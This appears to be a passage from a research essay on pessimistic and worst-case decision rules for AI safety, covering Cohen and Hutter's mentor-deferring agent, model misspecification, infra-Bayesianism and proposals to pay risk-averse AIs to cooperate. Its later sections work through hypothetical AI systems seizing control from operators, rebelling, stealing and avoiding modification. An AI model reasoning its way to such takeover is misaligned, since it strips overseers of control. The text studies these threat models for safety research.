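Two further results follow from the main theorem. First, let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking in that situation. The mentor never causes $E$, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it first, so $E$ probably never happens. This result again requires that a program can check for $E$ within the limits, and it covers only actions that the mentor has exactly zero chance of taking. If the mentor is a tired doctor with a one-in-a-million chance of prescribing a fatal dose, the result does not rule out the agent prescribing it.

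The second concerns events that a reward-seeking agent may cause because they help it obtain more reward later, such as seizing the keyboard on which its operators enter the rewards. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, an unprecedented event has no such use for their agent. Any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case return of zero from that moment on, because the twin predicts no reward after the event.

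Extreme pessimism does not always turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether it would, but found a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays ½, so it earns ¾ on average. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, by a margin that does not vanish.

An observer who compares the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the hypothesis that it is slightly biased towards heads is therefore certain to become 99% sure of the bias eventually. Let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes this sure. $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. It is unprecedented, and it happens however pessimistic the agent is. This is consistent with the main theorem because the theorem excludes the mentor's actions. When the agent is sufficiently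 pessimistic, the mentor must usually make the toss that convinces the observer, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to certainty.

This pattern is harmless in the coin example but could be dangerous elsewhere. An agent might run a chemical plant closer to its limits than the human operator ever did and then defer to the operator, whose ordinary next step could cause an accident. Trusting the mentor never to cause a catastrophe therefore means trusting the mentor in situations that the mentor would not have reached alone.

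Cohen's post partly addresses such delayed harm. "Taking an action that will eventually cause $E$, with at least a certain probability" is also an event, so it has its own twin. This event happens as soon as the agent takes the action. But detecting it requires forecasting, which may exceed the computing limits even if detecting $E$ does not. This event's twin may also have a much lower prior, in which case $\beta$ would have to be even higher.

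### What the guarantee assumes

Precedent is an imperfect guide to safety. If a doctor once gives the new treatment to a patient on the common drug and the patient happens to survive, the theorem no longer applies to that event because it has happened. A second such prescription is a separate event with its own twin, but the agent must be pessimistic enough to keep that twin in its set too.

The mentor must be someone who would not stumble into disaster, but does not have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter contrast their agent with systems in which a supervisor watches and intervenes. Such a supervisor may fail to see that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never stumble into that sequence.

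The true environment must also be among the agent's models. This assumption is mild if the models include every environment that a computer could simulate, but then the agent is impossible to run. That leaves open whether a practical uncertainty set would contain the twins. Later work has kept the assumption. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a safeguard that would block an action if harm is too probable under a cautious but still plausible theory. Its bounds also depend on how much probability the true theory retains, and they require that theory to have a prior above zero.

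### What the guarantee costs

In the post, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable". The paper includes an algorithm that approximates it, but the algorithm evaluates every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even if each step allowed only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm would have to evaluate more than $10^{414}$ futures.

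One idea in the post for a practical version is to train an adversary to look for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. RAMBO later trained a dynamics model against the policy in much this way, but without Cohen and Hutter's guarantee. Such an adversary protects the agent only from the failures it finds, and Cohen acknowledges that approximations might destroy the safety results. His doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), works on a smaller part of the problem, estimating uncertainty faster with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method.

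The performance results do not limit how long learning takes. A deferral probability of $1/t$ at step $t$ would satisfy them, giving about 7 deferrals in the first 1,000 steps and about 7 more between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. But the results would also hold for an agent that deferred at almost every step for its first billion steps. According to the post, a more pessimistic agent would probably need more observations before it starts to act.

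The most important doubt about the agent's usefulness is whether it would ever be much better than its mentor. We would also expect an imitator to match the mentor while asking for help less and less often, so Cohen and Hutter think the main value of their design is that it might outperform some mentors. Their informal argument is that an agent with $\beta=0.99$ should exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and they think people very often overlook patterns that well supported.

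The argument is harder to assess at the levels of pessimism the safety theorem requires. When $1-\beta$ is $10^{-10}$, the agent needs odds of about ten billion to one. It can reach those odds fairly quickly if evidence accumulates steadily. If each observation doubles the odds, starting from even, 99% confidence takes 7 observations and this level takes 34. But such evidence doesn't lower the twins' odds, so the agent can't benefit from a pattern that favors a sufficiently simple, unprecedented action until the mentor has tried that action. The agent can improve on the mentor by choosing better among precedented actions, as in the coin example, and much less by discovering new ones. Cohen writes in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe "might never learn to be particularly superhuman".

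Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, thought the basic idea was underrated because avoiding existential catastrophe in some sense only requires that AI systems do nothing drastic in new situations, and risk aversion is one way to achieve that. He compared pessimism with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for large effects on the world. For both, he thought it unclear whether a method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. If $\beta$ is high enough to make us confident that the agent is safe, the agent might always defer.

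*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post that builds on the paper, replies that an agent too pessimistic to act would at least fail gracefully. It proposes making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. That would make the agent more useful, but someone would have to select the questions, and the appeal of the original theorem is that it protects against events nobody has thought to ask about.

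## Failures outside the set of models considered

Cohen and Hutter's theorem can cover so many events because their agent starts with an enormous collection of models. An agent that people can actually run has to use a much smaller set, and it considers only the worst case within that set. Formenti (2026) writes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that maximin treats all the distributions in its set alike and excludes every other distribution. If no model in the set predicts a particular disaster, that disaster has no effect on the agent's choice, however severe it would be.

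Formenti separates ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which model in the set is right, from misspecification, the possibility that none of them is. More data reduces ambiguity but not misspecification. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) draws on a 1966 result that, under certain conditions, Bayesian updating over a set of wrong models concentrates on the one closest to the truth. Suppose an agent's only models of a coin give heads a probability of 60% or 90%, and the coin is fair. After enough tosses, the agent is almost certain that the probability is 60%. Pessimism no longer helps, because the only model the agent still finds plausible is wrong.

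### Unlisted outcomes, zero probabilities and discarded models

A disaster may be missing from the agent's description of the world. For example, no model of recovery scores can predict the kidney damage at the clinic, however wide the range of scores. Formenti compares misspecification to the gap between the statistician L. J. Savage's "small world", which the decision-maker has described, and his "grand world", which she has not.

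Sometimes the description includes the disaster, but every model gives it a probability of zero. This can easily happen when the models' probabilities are set to observed frequencies. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000, there is about an 8% chance that none of 2,500 patients dies, in which case the models would give death a probability of zero.

The agent may also discard a suitable model as too improbable, or be unable to represent one because it is too complex. Suppose an agent forms its set from the most probable models, as Cohen and Hutter's does, with $\beta=0.99$. Its leading model has a probability of 99.5% and predicts a reward of 10 for an unfamiliar action. Another model, with a probability of 0.4%, predicts −1,000. Because the leading model's probability already exceeds $\beta$, the set contains only that model, and the pessimist values the action at 10. An agent that averaged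 over all its models would value it at about 6, if the remaining models agree with the leading one. Given a familiar alternative worth 8, the averaging agent would choose the alternative, while the pessimist would still choose the unfamiliar action. Discarding improbable models can therefore make a pessimist less cautious than an agent that simply averages over all its models.

### Distance from a nominal model

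Designers often build an uncertainty set around a *nominal* model, their best single estimate, by including every model within a certain distance of it. The measure of distance decides whether an outcome to which the nominal model gives zero probability can enter the set. The KL divergence of an alternative model $p$ from the nominal model $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If $q(x)=0$ for some outcome $x$ with $p(x)>0$, then $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, so the set of models with $D(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$ excludes $p$ at any finite radius $\epsilon$.

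Suppose an action ordinarily brings a reward of 10, a catastrophe would bring −1,000, and the nominal model gives the catastrophe no chance. With a KL set, the worst case is 10 whatever the radius. A total-variation set with a radius of 0.05 lets the probability of any event change by up to 0.05, so the worst model moves 5% of the probability to the catastrophe:

$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times(-1000)=-40.5$$

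This works only if the designer listed the catastrophe as an outcome. If the list contained only rewards of 10 and 0, the same radius would give a worst case of 9.5.

With a KL set, the difference between zero and a very small probability matters a great deal. If the nominal model gave the catastrophe one chance in a million, a radius of 0.05 would allow models that give it a probability of about 0.64%, and the worst case would fall from 10 to about 3.5. Designers can therefore close this gap by giving every listed outcome some small probability.

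The order of the two models in the divergence also matters. A set that limits $D(q\,\|\,p)$ instead allows the catastrophe a probability of up to 4.9%, even when the nominal model gives it none. Jiang and Xie's set of well-fitting candidates limits the divergence in this direction. It can therefore include models that allow catastrophes absent from the records, unless the designer left those models out of the candidates.

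### An added allowance for error in every model

Some economists have tried to build the possibility that every model is wrong into the decision rule itself. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, describe a decision-maker who judges plans under a set $Q$ of *structured* models and also under *unstructured* alternatives that are statistically close to them. Structured models have some scientific or practical motivation, while unstructured ones serve only to represent possible errors. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a family of such rules from axioms about preferences. With KL divergence as the distance, the value of a policy is

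$$V(\pi)=\min_{p}\left\{J_p(\pi)+\lambda\min_{q\in Q}D(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

As in the soft version of worst-case planning that roughly fits MOPO, an adversary incurs a penalty for each unit of divergence. Here the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit, and divergence is measured from the nearest structured model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt". When $\lambda$ is infinite, the adversary can't leave $Q$, and the rule becomes ordinary maximin. They class maximin as neutral towards misspecification because it is cautious about which structured model is right but doesn't allow for all of them being wrong.

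The amount of protection depends heavily on $\lambda$. Suppose the action's ordinary reward is 10 and $Q$ contains a single model, which gives the catastrophe a probability of one in a million. The action's value is 7.6 at $\lambda=100$ and −309 at $\lambda=50$. A designer with no records of the catastrophe has little basis for choosing between these values of $\lambda$. If the model gives the catastrophe zero probability, the action's value is 10 at every $\lambda$, so with KL divergence the belt protects against wrong probabilities but not against an outcome that every structured model rules out. All the divergences in the paper have this limitation, although the general theory also permits distances that don't.

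*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* has separate parameters for the fear of misspecification and the attitude to ambiguity, so some caution about misspecification remains even after the data have singled out one model.

### Why a few networks need not include the twin

Cohen and Hutter's proof requires the set to include a twin, a model that matches the true environment until some event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. They note that the result holds for any set in which every model has a twin for each event in question. A handful of trained networks may not meet this condition. Training favours networks that predict the records well, and a twin predicts them exactly as well as the original, so training neither rules out twins nor steers networks towards them.

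A designer could add the twins by hand, but someone would first have to list the events. For five networks and 20 events, that means 100 more models. Each twin would set the worst case for its event to zero, which has much the same effect as forbidding the event.

The alternative is to include so many models that the twins are bound to be among them, but nobody can run such an agent. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, explained a further obstacle in an interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents just as complex, so no exact description of the world can be among the hypotheses, a problem learning theorists call *non-realizability*. More computing power lets the agent consider more complex hypotheses, but it also makes the agent, and so the world, more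 complex.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with non-realizability. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains all distributions that satisfy that description, whatever they predict for the odd-numbered bits. Even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for any computer to predict, the agent can still use what it knows about the even-numbered ones.

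The agent has a prior probability $w_i$ for each hypothesis $\mathcal K_i$ and values a policy at

$$\sum_i w_i\min_{M\in\mathcal K_i}J_M(\pi)$$

The decision rule takes the worst-case value within each hypothesis and averages these values across hypotheses. The rule is ordinary Bayesian averaging if each hypothesis contains a single model, and maximin if there is only one hypothesis.

A broad hypothesis can include twins without anyone listing events. For example, the hypothesis that patients at the clinic score at least 0.55 as long as doctors use only the usual treatment leaves open what happens once doctors depart from it. It therefore includes environments in which a new drug combination cures everyone and others in which it ends all reward, so the combination's worst case under this hypothesis is zero.

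A maximin agent can reverse its choice after an observation if it simply updates each distribution it considers. Formenti describes an example of Ellsberg's in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on red or yellow might have only a 1/3 chance, so the agent chooses the first. If the agent then learns that the drawn ball is not yellow and updates each distribution, the chance of black could be as low as zero, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so it now prefers the second bet.

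Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal by keeping a record of what each bet would have earned if the ball had been yellow. With $y$ yellow balls, the bet on black is then worth $(60-y)/90+y/90$, which is always 2/3. The bet on red is worth $30/90+y/90$, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps its original bet.

A reader of the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism questioned whether agents should consider worst cases at all. The reader pointed out that in the worst case a person has a stroke within seconds, yet nobody chooses policies by how they turn out in that case. The reader added that an incomplete set of hypotheses gives neither the true worst case nor the true average. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. For example, one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can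 learn that this hypothesis holds. She argued that averaging over a prior requires the false belief that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute, whereas her theory requires only that some of the universe's properties be simple and easy to compute.

This answers the objection that worst-case planning is too pessimistic better than the objection that the set of models is incomplete. It helps that the agent no longer needs an exact model of the world, but Kosoy says on AXRP that the agent learns and exploits a hypothesis if the real world lies inside the set that hypothesis describes. The theory also still needs a description of what can happen. A hypothesis doesn't have to predict every bit, but even the bits it doesn't predict must be part of the sequence.

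The prior that moderates the agent's pessimism also weakens the protection that pessimism provides. Suppose the clinic's agent has two hypotheses. One is precise but wrong, and gives the new combination a score of 0.9 and the usual treatment 0.6. The other is the broad hypothesis, with worst-case scores of 0 for the new combination and 0.55 for the usual treatment. The agent stays with the usual treatment only if the broad hypothesis has more than about 35% of the weight. Under plain maximin, the agent would stay with the usual treatment if it considered the broad hypothesis at all.

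### Bandits with a trapped arm

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present an infra-Bayesian agent that they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation. It handles single-state problems with a limited number of outcomes. They first checked that the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one on four ordinary bandit problems when each hypothesis was a single distribution.

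They then tested a bandit in which one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and would keep doing so even if the first arm gave more reward for a long time. In the worst case, it averages 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would give, whereas an agent that always pulled the first arm could average 0.5 less. The comparison with Bayesian agents is weak because each of them began certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

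Their trap experiment comes closer to the safety problem. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also sometimes gives −1,000. The reported losses imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead takes the worse of the safe and risky cases, while using ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more. Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy over the whole run:

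| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided whichever arm seemed to give the higher reward, because that was the arm that could be trapped. This prevented most catastrophes in risky worlds, but in safe worlds the agent pulled the worse arm almost every time. It lost 0.4 per pull there, and its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs, also failed to avoid the trap. With the wrong prior, it had a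 catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

The large advantage over Bayesian agents depends on a prior that is wrong by a factor of 99. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the better-paying arm is worth less than the other once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that initially gave a risky world a 5% probability would therefore also start by avoiding that arm.

Both agents had the trap among their hypotheses from the start, which is a more serious limit for anyone worried about unforeseen disasters. The experiment tests what happens when an agent gives a known danger the wrong probability, but not what happens when none of its hypotheses allows for the danger. Aryal and colleagues also note that their method works only with small hypothesis spaces, and they leave continuous states, neural networks and decisions over several steps to later work.

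### When every action looks equally bad

A designer worried about omissions could add an outcome called "anything else", give it a reward of −1,000, and let every action lead to it with probability up to 0.05. This would cover disasters that nobody had described. The twins similarly predict the lowest possible reward without specifying what has gone wrong.

But an equal allowance for every action doesn't make an agent prefer familiar actions. Suppose an unfamiliar action ordinarily brings 10 and a familiar one 8. With the added outcome, their worst cases are −40.5 and −42.4, so the agent still takes the unfamiliar action. If the designer raises the allowance to 1, both worst cases become −1,000 and maximin gives no reason to choose one over the other. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn more generally that if we allow too many ways for a model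 to be wrong, we may find little of value to say about the decision.

Planning with this set favours familiar actions only if their allowance is smaller. With an allowance of 0.001, the familiar action has a worst case of about 7, far above −40.5. About 3,000 records without a disaster would support an allowance that small at 95% confidence, provided that conditions stay the same and that the records would have shown the disaster. The clinic's records would not meet the second requirement because they omit kidney damage, so the agent would give its smallest allowance to the treatment that causes it.

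When all actions have equally bad worst cases, the agent needs a rule other than maximin to choose between them. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor if every worst case is zero, and Aryal and colleagues' agent breaks ties at random. Under the infra-Bayesian average, a hypothesis in which nothing helps changes every action's value by the same amount, so the choice depends on the other hypotheses. Plain maximin doesn't average over hypotheses, so if the worst cases are all terrible but slightly unequal, it selects the action with the least terrible one, even when the difference comes from the least plausible model in the set.

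## Whether planning for the worst case rewards drastic action

Maximin selects the action whose worst result is least bad, and that action can be a drastic one. Suppose an AI system can either wait for instructions or seize control from its operators. In a benign world, the operators protect whatever the system is working on. In a threatening world, someone will destroy the work unless the system is in control. The expected returns are:

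| Action | Benign world | Threatening world |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Seize control | 40 | 30 |

Waiting returns 0 in the worst case and seizing control returns 30, so a maximin agent seizes control. It does this however unlikely the threat is, as long as its uncertainty set includes the threatening world. An agent that maximises expected return and gives the threat a 1% chance values waiting at 99 and seizing control at 39.9, so it waits. It would seize control only if it gave the threat a probability above two-thirds.

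An agent that minimises its largest regret also waits if it must commit to one action, because its regret is at most 30 if it waits but could be 60 if it seizes control. But if it can randomise, it seizes control with probability one-third, which lowers its largest expected regret to 20.

Pessimism favours waiting if waiting has a good enough worst case. If waiting were worth 35 in the threatening world, the maximin agent would wait. The usual treatment at the clinic had this advantage, because thousands of records limited how badly it could plausibly turn out. An AI system may have no comparable evidence about what will happen if it leaves a decision to people.

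### A world in which seizing control is ruinous

Pessimism can also restrain the agent if the set always contains a model in which the drastic action is ruinous. Cohen and Hutter's twins are such models, and they make an unprecedented event useless to the agent as a means to later reward. If the table had a third world, in which waiting yields 100 and seizing control yields 0, both actions would have a worst case of 0 and the choice would depend on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that breaks ties at random seizes control half the time, while Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. Seizing control has to yield the lowest possible reward in the third world. If it yielded 10 there, a maximin agent would still seize control.

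The tie disappears if the agent can randomise. If it seizes control with probability 10/13 (about 77%), its expected return is about 23 in both the threatening world and the third one, and about 54 in the benign world. Its worst-case expected return is then about 23, so a rule that makes it defer when that value is zero does not apply. To rely on that rule, designers must either prevent the agent from randomising or forbid every action that would have a worst case of zero if taken with certainty.

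Making an agent more pessimistic can make it more drastic before it makes it safe. Suppose the agent gives the benign world a probability of 98.9%, the threatening world 1% and the third world 0.1%. As in Cohen and Hutter's design, it adds models to its set in order of probability until their total exceeds $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Worlds in the set | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Benign | Wait |
| 0.995 | Benign, threatening | Seize control |
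| 0.9995 | All three | Defer to the mentor |

A designer who raised $\beta$ from 0.98 to 0.995 as a precaution would turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one. But if the agent assigned the third world a higher probability than the threatening one, raising $\beta$ would take it from waiting to deferring without a dangerous stage in between.

### Threats that no action can avert

An infra-Bayesian agent averages the worst cases of its hypotheses, so a hypothesis under which nothing helps has no influence on its choice. For example, an agent that must pull one of two arms might give 95% of its weight to the hypothesis that this is an ordinary game, in which the arms are worth 0.7 and 0.5. The other 5% goes to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor strike that kills the agent. Both arms have a worst case of 0 under the meteor hypothesis, so their weighted averages are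 0.665 and 0.475, and the agent pulls the same arm as it would if it had never considered meteors. A hypothesis in which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does would also have no effect on its choice.

Some actions, such as calling one's parents to say goodbye, might still have a little value even if a meteor is coming. A plain maximin agent with the meteor in its set would spend its time on goodbyes. If a call is worth 0.1 in that case, it adds only 0.005 to the infra-Bayesian average, so the infra-Bayesian agent makes the call only if doing so loses less than about 0.005 in the ordinary game. An unlikely disaster can therefore still change this agent's behaviour, but only when the change sacrifices little value in the ordinary game.

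The same reasoning applies to the table. Suppose one broad hypothesis contains all three worlds, and a precise hypothesis contains only the benign one. If the agent must choose one action outright, the broad hypothesis gives both actions 0, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent then waits because of the precise hypothesis, even if that hypothesis has very little weight. If the broad hypothesis leaves out the world in which seizing control is ruinous, it gives seizing control 30 and waiting 0, and the agent seizes control if the broad hypothesis has more than two-thirds of the weight.

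Removing hopeless cases can also make drastic action more likely. Suppose an agent gives 90% of its weight to a world in which every action scores 0, 8% to the threatening world and 2% to the benign one. Waiting is worth 2 and seizing control is worth 3.2, so the agent seizes control, although it sees only an 8% chance that this is the better choice. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same beliefs would do the same.

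### Why control tends to look robust

A plan that depends on other people's cooperation has a poor worst case if the agent's set of models includes one in which they refuse. Money, computing power and control over decisions are useful in many such models and for many purposes. This is one form of *instrumental convergence*, which Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, describe as the fact that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive, acquire resources and avoid modification. A search for plans that work even if people refuse to cooperate may therefore often find plans for gaining control.

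This argument shows that control would be useful to have, but not that trying to get it is the most robust plan. An attempt can fail or provoke new opposition, and the scores in the table apply only if it succeeds. The argument also covers almost any goal an agent might have, but training produces particular goals, so we can't infer from this result what a trained agent will want or whether it will see a realistic way to get control.

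A known chance of failure may not deter a maximin agent. If seizing control succeeds half the time and otherwise scores 0, its expected return falls to 20 in the benign world and 15 in the threatening one. The agent still prefers seizing control to waiting, because its worst-case expected return is 15, compared with 0 for waiting. The agent would have to be risk-averse to count a known chance of failure against an action beyond its effect on expected return.

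### Paying a risk-averse AI to cooperate

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. Their main concern is a *misaligned* AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Such an AI may have little to lose by rebelling if people would shut it down or modify it as soon as it pursued its goals openly. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, which corresponds to a higher value of waiting in the table.

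They recommend a utility function with *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth, including the present value of future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. With $\alpha=0.01$ per dollar, a guaranteed 40 dollars has a utility of 0.33, and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, so the AI takes the 40 dollars. Because utility never exceeds 1, even the resources of the whole universe are worth only slightly more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

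Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people would keep a promise of payment with a probability of 51%. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or if people break their promise. It then cooperates for a payment $x$ if

$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right)>0.5$$

This requires about 394 dollars, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI that maximised its expected resources would demand about 98% of the universe, since 0.51 times the payment would have to exceed half the universe. However, no payment would be enough for the risk-averse AI if it thought a successful rebellion was more likely than being paid.

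This AI is averse to risk but not to ambiguity, because it assigns a probability to every outcome and maximises expected utility. Adding ambiguity aversion could make the deal fail. Suppose the chance of payment could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, while the chance of a successful rebellion is known to be 50%. An AI that uses the midpoint, 55%, cooperates for about 240 dollars. An AI that plans for the worst case uses 30% and rebels no matter how much it is offered.

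Too much risk aversion creates a different problem, because it can lead an AI to prefer small, reliable thefts to larger but less certain rewards for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of receiving 394 dollars for cooperating with a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars. With $\alpha=0.01$, where higher $\alpha$ means more risk aversion, the AI cooperates, but it would steal if $\alpha$ were above about 0.07.

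### Preventing catastrophes and removing human interference

Critics of the proposal objected that a risk-averse AI is much like a risk-neutral one with a very strong goal of preventing something bad. Preventing bad outcomes throughout the future could require taking control, so the usual problems of misalignment would return.

This objection has some force because the utility function levels off for gains but falls without limit for losses. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that scores the world by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With $\alpha=0.01$, it would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

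They reply that such an AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it. Adding 394 blue paperclips to a catastrophe of 2,000 red ones offsets only about a fifth of the damage measured in paperclips, but it multiplies the utility loss by $e^{-3.94}$, which removes about 98% of that loss.

In their example, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, independent of the AI's success or payment. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling leaves a 10% chance of one. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI receives its payment and can use it to make blue paperclips, which softens the catastrophe. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of a full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a softened one. A softened catastrophe counts for only about 2% as much, so cooperating is equivalent to a 9.998% chance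 of a full catastrophe. The AI cooperates because this is slightly less than the 10% chance from rebelling.

The margin is narrow, and even an unlimited payment would widen it only to 0.2 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the AI is as likely to receive and use its payment during a catastrophe as at any other time. If the chance during a catastrophe were 49% instead of 51%, cooperating would leave a 10.2% chance of a full catastrophe, and the AI would rebel whatever people offered. This assumption is a serious weakness, because during a catastrophe people may be unable to pay the AI, and it may be unable to use what it receives.

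Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. It might even take the drastic step of trying to drive humanity extinct to guard against worse fates.

Paying the AI also makes it more willing to follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe. If it has a probability $p$ of receiving and using its payment in a catastrophe, it will accept instructions that multiply the risk by up to about $1/(1-p)$, which is a doubling at $p=50\%$ and a tenfold increase at 90%. When the initial risk is very low, however, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would obey only if $p$ were above 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. They think it fits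 better with an AI that aims to follow instructions within set limits.

Humans are another source of risk for a misaligned AI. Even small actions can affect which people are born and what they do, so the AI can't predict how many paperclips the world will eventually contain. Taking over would reduce this uncertainty. To measure the effect, Thornley and MacAskill add the same kind of random variation to every outcome except a successful takeover, which they value at 1,000 paperclips. The payment needed for the AI to cooperate rises from 392.95 paperclips' worth to at most 393.18, however large the variation.

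The increase is small because a rebellion would leave the AI unpaid and exposed to human unpredictability 50% of the time, while cooperation would do so only 49% of the time. A payment adds paperclips in the remaining cases, so a slightly larger one is enough to make cooperation the better choice. This reply is stronger than the one about catastrophes because it allows for any amount of variation, but it still assumes that human behaviour is equally unpredictable whether the AI cooperates or fails in a rebellion.

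Neither reply applies to an AI that is almost certain it could take over. An AI sure of receiving 800 dollars would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%, but a very powerful AI might be that confident. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and hope that weaker AIs could first help align the more powerful ones. Critics point out that a cautious AI might only postpone its takeover. In the meantime, people could pay it to reveal its goals or do safety research, but that is useful only if they act on what they learn.

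### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can afford to train an AI on gambles over small sums, but its risk aversion would matter most when it had a chance to take over the world, which is a large distribution shift. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on small gambles carries over to much larger ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars. With the largest test prizes, the comparison spanned 98 orders of magnitude.

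Each test included a safe option that represented cooperating with humans. Before training, the model chose it about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. Four kinds of training or intervention raised that rate:

| Method | What it changes | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Adds questions in which the best options are exactly tied | About 70% |
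| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to prefer risk-averse answers to alternatives | 52% |
| Activation steering | Alters the network's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

The effect also appeared in models other than Qwen3-8B. But Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A single failure might be enough for a world takeover, and a model that made the safe choice 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of doing so ten times in a row if the choices were independent.

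Another approach is to train a model's general character rather than its answers to gambles. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse AI and trained four language models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. The training used open-ended situations and excluded menus of two options with explicit probabilities. The researchers then changed the form of the test, for example by asking the model to act through a software tool or by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely".

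On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions averaged 90% and 95% correct choices in these altered tests, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The character-trained results come from the best of twelve character descriptions, so choosing the best one may explain part of the lead. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. When there was no menu of options, the models trained on gambles often put their whole budget into the risky choice. This is particularly worrying because a real opportunity to rebel would probably not come as a menu with prices and odds.

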